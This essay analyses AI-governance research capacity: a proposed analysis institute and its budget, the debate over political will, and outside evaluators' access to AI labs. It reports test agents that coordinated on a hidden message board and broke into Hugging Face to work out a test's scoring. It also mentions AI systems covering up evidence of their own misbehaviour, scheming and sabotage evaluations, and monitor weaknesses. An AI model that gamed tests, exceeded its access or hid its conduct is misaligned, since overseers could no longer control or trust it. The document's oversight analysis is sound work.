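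Summer visitors keep their jobs and return to students they can supervise and colleagues they can argue with, but they stop working on the subject when the summer ends unless somebody pays for them to continue. A chair keeps one person on the subject for decades, if the university uses the money as agreed. When MacArthur paid for security posts, many universities spent the money on posts they already had. A donor could reduce that risk by offering several years of research money to established scholars who move part of their work to AI, and a permanent post only to those whose work proves useful.

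Reserving a fixed share of research budgets for such scholars would give them steadier funding. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Most of that money would pay engineers to make systems safer. The genome project's 5% is a closer model for paying analysts. The same share would fund a lot of analysis in AI, since 5% of a $240 million programme is $12 million.

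A government can require such a set-aside in its own research grants or on public supercomputers, but most frontier research happens in companies. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to one safety team, but that commitment ended when the team was disbanded. A company set-aside would be more reliable if a contract or law required the company to pay an outside body, which could then choose its own researchers.

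### Wallsten's institute

Wallsten's March 2026 plan for a new institution is the most detailed. RAND's analysts developed a set of concepts that rival governments could use to discuss nuclear weapons, and Wallsten wants ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers to spend a decade or more doing the same for AI. Twelve other permanent staff would support them, and 20 to 30 visitors would come each year. By comparison, one European proposal for a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory modelled on the particle-physics centre, calls for 3,000 staff and €35 billion.

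Wallsten would have his scholars study when competition between developers makes AI safer and when it makes AI more dangerous, whether governments could verify part of an agreement, and which rules backfire. Every year they would assess whether companies' safety frameworks restrain the companies. They would also maintain formal models of competition in AI and establish the facts after a failure. They would have no laboratory, and he thinks they would not need access to companies' AI models. An experienced editor would work with them on their papers, instead of a communications team simplifying the papers afterwards.

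The itemised budget is $11.62 million a year. Research accounts for $4.8 million, including $3 million to pay the resident scholars. Administration accounts for $2.45 million, including $500,000 for the director. The $1.5 million for visitors covers exactly 20 stipends of $75,000 or 30 of $50,000, so the travel and housing he also promises them would need separate funding.

Wallsten suggests that AI companies fund a $250 million endowment. Donors would have no seats on the board, no veto and no way to recover the money. Meta similarly funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what people may post, through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million at first and another $150 million in 2022. A board that needs a second gift has some reason to stay on good terms with the donor, even if the trust's terms protect its independence. Wallsten's institute would avoid this problem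 only if it could cover its costs from investment income.

That would be tight. Spending $11.62 million a year from $250 million means drawing 4.65%, so the investments would have to average that return above inflation indefinitely. Drawing a more cautious 4% would provide $10 million a year, and supporting the full budget at that rate would take about $290 million.

His model for the organisation is the Santa Fe Institute. Scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory founded it in 1984 to study complex systems. It has a small resident faculty who choose their own questions and a large network of researchers with jobs elsewhere. Companies pay to hear its ideas but do not direct its research. It has operated for four decades outside any university or government.

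Wallsten reports that the founders hoped for a $300 million endowment, but the institute still runs on $9 million to $11 million a year and had deficits in 2022 and 2023. The precedent therefore shows that such an institute can survive, but not that anyone will endow it. For this reason, he includes an $800,000 annual reserve and suggests that the proposed institute also seek grants, members and several donors. Each additional source would make it less dependent on one funder, but would also take time and bring back some of the pressures that the endowment was meant to remove.

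The Santa Fe Institute also generally avoids policy, whereas Wallsten's scholars would have to be useful to officials. He believes independent peers produced the best nuclear thinking without anyone managing them, but the bomber-base study began with a question from the Air Force, and a team with varied skills spent years answering it. Wallsten cites a study of six interdisciplinary research centres, most of which were "loosely connected individuals searching for intersections". Fourteen brilliant people who each follow their own interests could easily end up the same way. One person on his staff would track upcoming government decisions and get papers to the right offices, but that would do little to replace a client who is waiting for an answer.

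### The cost per head

The OTA's budget is a useful check on the price. Graves and Schuman put it at $22 million in 1995, or $37 million in 2019 dollars. American consumer prices had risen by roughly another 28% by early 2026, so the equivalent is now about $47 million. The table's figure for the institute's visitors is based on an assumed 25 people a year staying four and a half months each, equal to about nine full-time staff.

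| Body and people counted | Annual cost in 2026 dollars | Full-time staff | Cost per head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTA, employees only | $47 million | 143 | $330,000 |
| OTA, with contractors | $47 million | About 200 | $240,000 |
| Wallsten's institute, permanent staff | $11.6 million | 26 | $450,000 |
| Wallsten's institute, with visitors | $11.6 million | About 35 | $330,000 |

The institute would cost 35% to 40% more per head on either basis. This is partly because a staff of 26 still needs a director, a controller and a board, and partly because of the reserve. Without the reserve, the cost per permanent staff member falls to about $415,000.

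The two sets of figures are not fully comparable. OTA's come from a real budget, though its staff numbers are uncertain. Wallsten's are a plan, and new organisations often cost more than their founders expect. Pay for people with doctorates may have risen faster than consumer prices, which would make OTA's costs look too low. As part of Congress, OTA may also have received services that never appeared in its accounts.

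The two bodies would also produce different things. OTA published about 34 reports and papers a year on questions that committees had asked, at roughly $1.4 million each in 2026 dollars. At that price, the institute's budget would pay for about eight a year. But a single idea as useful as second-strike capability would justify decades of spending. The institute's fourteen scholars might equally well never produce one.

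### Wallsten's objections to his own plan

Wallsten lists several reasons why he might be wrong, including that regulation can protect large companies from competitors and that some controls may be impossible to enforce. For example, smugglers got at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips into China in 2025. These are good arguments against particular rules, but they don't count much against an institute that would study which rules work, unless its founders had already decided that AI needs more regulation. Wallsten acknowledges this danger, since founders influence an institution most when they write its charter and choose its first board.

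A more serious objection is that governments could adapt arrangements they already have. For example, they could certify AI developers much as they certify airlines, and refuse market access to those that fail. Wallsten replies that nobody understands competition in AI well enough to know which arrangements to copy. That may be true, but people learned a lot about aviation safety by running airlines and investigating crashes. Governments could try certification on a small scale while scholars study the results.

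Donors could also expand existing groups. Wallsten estimates CSET's budget at $8 million to $10 million a year, so his $12 million would more than double it. He prefers a new institute because CSET belongs to a university and depends heavily on one foundation. A ten-year grant from a second donor would ease both problems before a new institute could hire its staff. However, an established group has its own habits and commitments, and might spend the money on more of what it already does.

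He also considers setting up several small institutes, but thinks too few people are ready for this work, so they should begin in one place. If the pool is that small, though, a new institute may hire from existing ones. Fourteen scholars are less than 3% of the roughly 515 clear analysts on McAleese's lists, and if all fourteen came from those lists, the total number of analysts would not grow. The institute would add most by recruiting economists and strategists who do not yet work on AI, and the visitors' programme would help with this too.

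The last objection is that AI may not present a single problem for strategists to solve. Early nuclear analysts could agree that they wanted to prevent a catastrophic war, but people who study AI have no comparable shared aim. The field might develop more like the internet, through technical standards, competition and a patchwork of laws. Wallsten answers that finding out would cost only $12 million a year, while needing the concepts and not having them could cost much more. The comparison is fair, but it would justify almost any cheap research on a large risk. The argument holds only if the institute has a reasonable chance of success, which he does not estimate.

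He proposes that the founders redesign or abandon the institute if its research has not informed a single policy, regulation or company decision after five years. On his timetable, it would have spent about $35 million to $47 million by then. The test is too easy to pass, because a team of lobbyists could find one official willing to say that a paper had been helpful. The five-year limit is also harsh, since the Air Force accepted the main point of RAND's bomber-base study eight years after RAND began. It is unclear who would close an institute that had $250 million and no donor able to withdraw it. The founders would do better to write the test into the charter, with outside reviewers and a named charity to receive the remaining money if the institute closes.

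### The case that political will is scarcer

All these measures are based on the assumption that societies lack analysis. The founder of ML4Good, who also runs the French think tank CeSIA, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that people already know enough to act. He acknowledges that CeSIA does the kind of advocacy he wants others to fund.

Part of his evidence is that companies and governments ignore measures that experts already recommend. SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. The American government's AI plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people buying the makings of a dangerous germ, but suppliers still have no legal duty to do so.

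He also thinks that most of the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence on AI policy have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is a guess from his own meetings, but he offers some figures in support. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. By mid-2026 about 40 members of the US Congress, or roughly 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He says the number doubles every five and a half months, but that can't be true of the whole period, because five members doubling at that rate for forty months would become more than 700, and Congress has 535.

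The CeSIA head's weakest figures come from a United Nations consultation on AI. Only one of its 1,534 written submissions contained the word "takeover" and 15 contained "superintelligence", compared with 518 that mentioned cyber threats. A reader then had an AI model check the submissions for the idea instead of the words, and found that 108, or 7%, raised the loss of human control. The CeSIA head replied that fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or anything comparable, which is a narrower claim than his first one.

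He blames the shortage of advocates partly on how the field rewards people. He cites an estimate that American AI governance had about 202 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates in 2025, or 3.6 to one. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher. The estimate came from an advocate whose organisation was losing its funding. It excludes that organisation's ten staff; including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one.

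Supporters of this view sometimes say that influence equals the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy, so brilliant ideas with no advocates achieve nothing. Suppose quality grows with the number of researchers r as r^α, and power with the number of advocates a as a^β. For a fixed total number of people, the best ratio is

r / a = α / β

If the two exponents are equal, half of the people should be advocates. Moving from the 2025 numbers to an even split would raise the product by about 48% if both exponents are 1, but only about 22% if both are 0.5. If the exponent for research is 3.6 times the one for advocacy, the 2025 ratio was already right. Nobody has measured either exponent, so the formula shows only that having no researchers or no advocates is a mistake.

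### The reply that governments lack tested designs

Officials who want to act still need specific measures they can take. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) surveyed policy documents from the EU, the United States and China, and found significant gaps in the technical tools governments would need to do what they want. For instance, an official can require a company to prove that its model is safe, but the requirement means little without a test that distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

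The CeSIA head's own evidence partly supports this reply. SaferAI's scores imply that adopting the industry's best practices would raise Anthropic's score from 35% to 59%, and that the remaining 41 points would require practices that no company follows. Some of those practices may exist on paper, but no frontier company has tried them. More than 200 of the UN submissions called for "red lines" that AI must never cross, and the research the CeSIA head still wants includes work on turning such lines into usable rules.

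Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, make the disagreement clearer. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort, and 7% under a strong international agreement. He later raised the second figure to 19%, and said a lot depends on how well governments carry out the agreement. The CeSIA head thinks governments do this well when they care enough about the agreement. Wallsten would say they also need to know which inspections work. All the percentages are guesses, but historians of arms control could help explain why good agreements fail.

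Both camps neglect the people who turn ideas into legal text. A paper may recommend that governments monitor large computing centres without saying which centres, who reports what to whom, or what happens to a company that refuses. Legislators have no time to work out these details, and advocates need to have them ready when a legislator asks. Drafting them requires lawyers who know the technology, and the work would be useful even if the two camps never agree.

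### What would settle the argument

If political will is scarce, we should expect legislatures to pass existing proposals quickly and with little rewriting once voters and politicians start to care, and the resulting rules to work. Mandatory DNA screening would be a good test, because experts have recommended it for years and it costs little. If Congress passes it soon after the political changes of late 2026, the CeSIA head will have a strong case. If analysis is scarce, interested politicians will get stuck on definitions and thresholds, ask for new studies, or pass laws that regulators cannot apply. The report that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force commissioned at its first meeting fits that pattern, though governments also commission reports to put off decisions.

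The European Union may provide a clearer answer because its rules for general-purpose AI models are already law, and enforcement began in August 2026. If the AI Office finds clear breaches but fines nobody, it lacks the will to enforce the rules. If it opens cases but cannot show whether a company's safeguards meet the standard, it needs better methods and more people who can use them.

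## How could people outside the companies get the evidence and tools they need?

To judge an AI company's safeguards, a regulator or scholar needs to know what they are and how well they work. The company holds most of that information, and outsiders who obtain it still need enough time and skill to make sense of it.

### Which questions need inside evidence?

Researchers can study some questions about frontier AI without help from its developers. A lawyer can compare treaties, and an economist can use prices, chip sales and the histories of other industries to study how competition affects safety.

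Capabilities are harder to study from outside. Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders can't test one that a company is still training or keeps for its own staff. They learn of an incident only if the company or a victim reports it. How far companies use AI in their own research is even harder to see. One way to find out is to ask people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's posts. But people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and only a company's own records could show the size of the error.

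More questions may come to require evidence from inside the companies. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a meeting in San Francisco where researchers worried that talent, computing power and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed companies.

### Wallsten's claim

Wallsten argues that strategic analysts can do without access to the companies' models, just as Schelling and Wohlstetter "did not need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory". They needed to know how destructive the weapons were, how fast they would arrive and what each side stood to gain. He adds that analysts who rely on companies' goodwill for access tend to drift towards consensus, so staying outside protects their independence.

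RAND's history supports him only in part. Wohlstetter's team never handled uranium, but it relied on secret Air Force estimates. Some of the equivalent facts about AI are public, such as the price of using a model, but others are not, such as how much AI speeds up AI research or how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) ignore their instructions.

Scholars at Wallsten's institute could build their models of competition from public information, guessing where facts are missing. It is harder to assess whether a safety framework restrains a company. That requires evidence that managers delayed or changed something because of the framework, and such evidence is mostly in internal messages and meeting notes.

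The institute would also produce accounts of failures, which most need evidence from inside the companies. Wallsten claims that none of the institute's work requires a model's weights or training data, and investigators could perhaps establish who did what from logs and interviews alone. But they would need more than that to explain why an AI system misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. Wallsten is therefore right about work on treaties and the theory of competition, but too optimistic about what incident investigations can do without this access.

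### The Hugging Face review

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

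They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. If so, hiding the answers better would do little to stop them. Hugging Face could have seen the attack arriving, but not the messages the agents had exchanged beforehand.

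OpenAI published its own report the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company had still not disclosed everything. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it, but readers would be unable to judge that for themselves.

The investigators had little time. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) If all three had spent eight hours a day reading the agents' messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered much less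 reliable than human researchers.

Reading a random sample would have saved time, but the investigators would have needed to read about 3,000 messages to be reasonably sure of finding something that appears in one message in a thousand. An air-crash investigator, by comparison, can usually study the wreckage for months and has the legal power to demand records.

Outsiders can do more when they have more time and a narrower task. METR reports that one of its employees and a Redwood colleague spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new ones. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

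### System cards and embedded evaluators

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. The card can give outsiders useful evidence, but the company chooses most of what goes into it. OpenAI says it has also supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* listed its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not enough time, which makes their results less reliable.

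In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would go further and bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as its own risk teams use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can talk to the researchers much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The researchers still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

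*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. METR has the highest. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

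OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and test its monitoring.
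- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused.

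Apollo's terms at OpenAI are weaker than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the Apollo team can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

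Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. That judgement is reasonable. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within the training run it studies is valuable, but a researcher who can look only at an agreed part of a company is unlikely to find problems elsewhere in it.

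### Can anyone make the companies cooperate?

The companies agreed to all this voluntarily. They also signed the White House accord of 29 September, which asks them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says its programme supports that commitment. But the accord has no legal force, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

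Laws provide a firmer basis. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, to say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models internally. The office can publish only anonymised summaries, so a scholar would learn roughly how many incidents there were but might not learn which company had them.

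The EU's AI Act goes further on access by letting the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. However, officials have to protect trade secrets. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define the term.

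Investigations and lawsuits can also bring out evidence. A court can order a company to hand over documents that the company would not show an invited evaluator. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can contest this allegation, and lawyers collect evidence to win a case rather than to give a balanced account.

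| Route | Who sees inside evidence | What they can publish | Legally binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System cards | Some outside testers, before release | Mostly what the company includes | Partly, in California |
| Anthropic's highest level of access | Six METR researchers | Their findings, with narrow redactions | No law requires it |
| OpenAI's programme | Four organisations, each with a set task | Their findings, after redactions | No law requires it |
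| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Not settled | No |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Anonymised summaries | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Findings without trade secrets | Yes |

Outsiders with the strongest legal right to information tend to give the public the least detail. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners can demand almost any information but generally keep what they find confidential. METR can publish much more, though Anthropic could presumably decide not to renew its access. A law guaranteeing access for independent researchers who are free to publish would work better than either arrangement.

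The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Details of a model's training would help competitors, and some safety findings would help criminals. Information could also leak from each additional organisation that is given access, and attackers can target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some publicly available models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

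### How access can lead to capture

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and practices between October 2025 and November 2026, and it could have done few of them without Anthropic's help.

Suppose an evaluator has found something embarrassing and expects to do N more reviews at the same company, each as useful to the public as this finding. If publishing carries a probability q of losing all future access, the expected cost is q × N reviews, while the benefit is one finding. Staying quiet then looks better when

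q × N > 1

For an evaluator with seven future reviews, even a 15% chance of losing access would be enough reason to stay quiet. This evaluator gains nothing personally by staying quiet and wants only to inform the public as much as possible, so people with good motives can be captured too. But the calculation leaves out the evaluator's reputation. If readers find out that it held something back, they will trust its next seven reviews less.

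Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see private evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR says it also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. That may have been necessary to get any report at all, because four competitors might well have refused to take part in a public ranking, but a legislator would probably want to know which company was the worst.

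Direct payment adds another pressure on evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against arrangements of this kind. By contrast, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

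Employees who talk to evaluators depend on the company even more. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

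Several safeguards would help. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing a company's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small group. OpenAI's agreements include rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. METR has also asked companies to let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly.

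An evaluator's right to describe what it could not see may be the most useful safeguard. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how this can work. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on private evidence, so readers would know which ones they had to take on trust.

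The timing of publication can also affect what the public learns. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September that give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. The delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding about how managers made a decision, which would not help an attacker.

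Even with these safeguards, the companies still choose their evaluators. A law could let a regulator choose them instead and charge the company. An evaluator would then have much less to lose by displeasing one company.

### Can AI do some of the analysis?

The Hugging Face investigators used AI because they had more material than three people could read. Many analysts have the same problem, and AI could help them compare hundreds of laws or check the arithmetic in a company's report. It could also ease the shortage of experienced staff, if its work is good enough.

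Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident, missing important details or very hard to understand. But without the agents, he and his colleagues would have had to ignore most of the messages.

AI has also struggled with more open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and companies have since released stronger models. The original authors may also have been hard to please on their own subject, although they were well placed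 to notice mistakes.

A poor draft can still save time if checking it is quick. Suppose an analysis takes a person H hours, checking an AI's version takes C hours, and a fraction f of those versions are so bad that the person has to start again. The expected time with AI is then

C + f × H

If H is 100 hours, C is 20 and half the versions fail, using AI takes 70 hours on average and saves 30. If checking takes 60 hours instead, using AI takes 110 hours on average and wastes 10. AI is therefore most useful where people can check its work quickly, as with a calculation or a search for every mention of a company. It is less useful for judging whether a treaty would hold, because a person would have to redo most of the thinking to check the answer.

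Forecasting is easier to check, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasts, found that its best human forecasters were still ahead of the models. It projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. If that trend has held, the models and the best human forecasters are now about equal. But most questions in such comparisons are settled within weeks or months. A model that predicts next month's election well may be no better than anyone else at predicting how AI will affect employment over twenty years.

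AI forecasts are also so cheap that an official could ask for a hundred. These would be worth less than a hundred independent opinions, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If every analyst is equally accurate and any two analysts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n of them is only as good as averaging this many independent analysts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of a hundred copies of a model have a correlation of 0.6, the copies are worth about 1.7 independent analysts, and adding more barely helps. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6. Both correlations are invented, and the copies would still forecast better than the people if each copy were accurate enough on its own. But an official who sees a hundred forecasts agree may become far more confident than the evidence justifies.

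If ministries, newspapers and think tanks all use similar AI models, they may overlook the same things. RAND's analysts also shared sources, but they came from different disciplines. A model might also be biased towards the company that built it, and analysts would find this hard to detect if they used the same model to look for it. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, which is a particular problem for anyone who relies on AI to read the logs.

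Analysts can reduce these risks by using models from competing companies and recording which model did each task. They can also have people check a random sample of the results, including items the AI marked as unimportant. For the Hugging Face messages, three people each reading one message a minute could have checked about 1,400 in an eight-hour day. That would have been enough to estimate the AI's error rate to within about three percentage points, though not to find every rare mistake.
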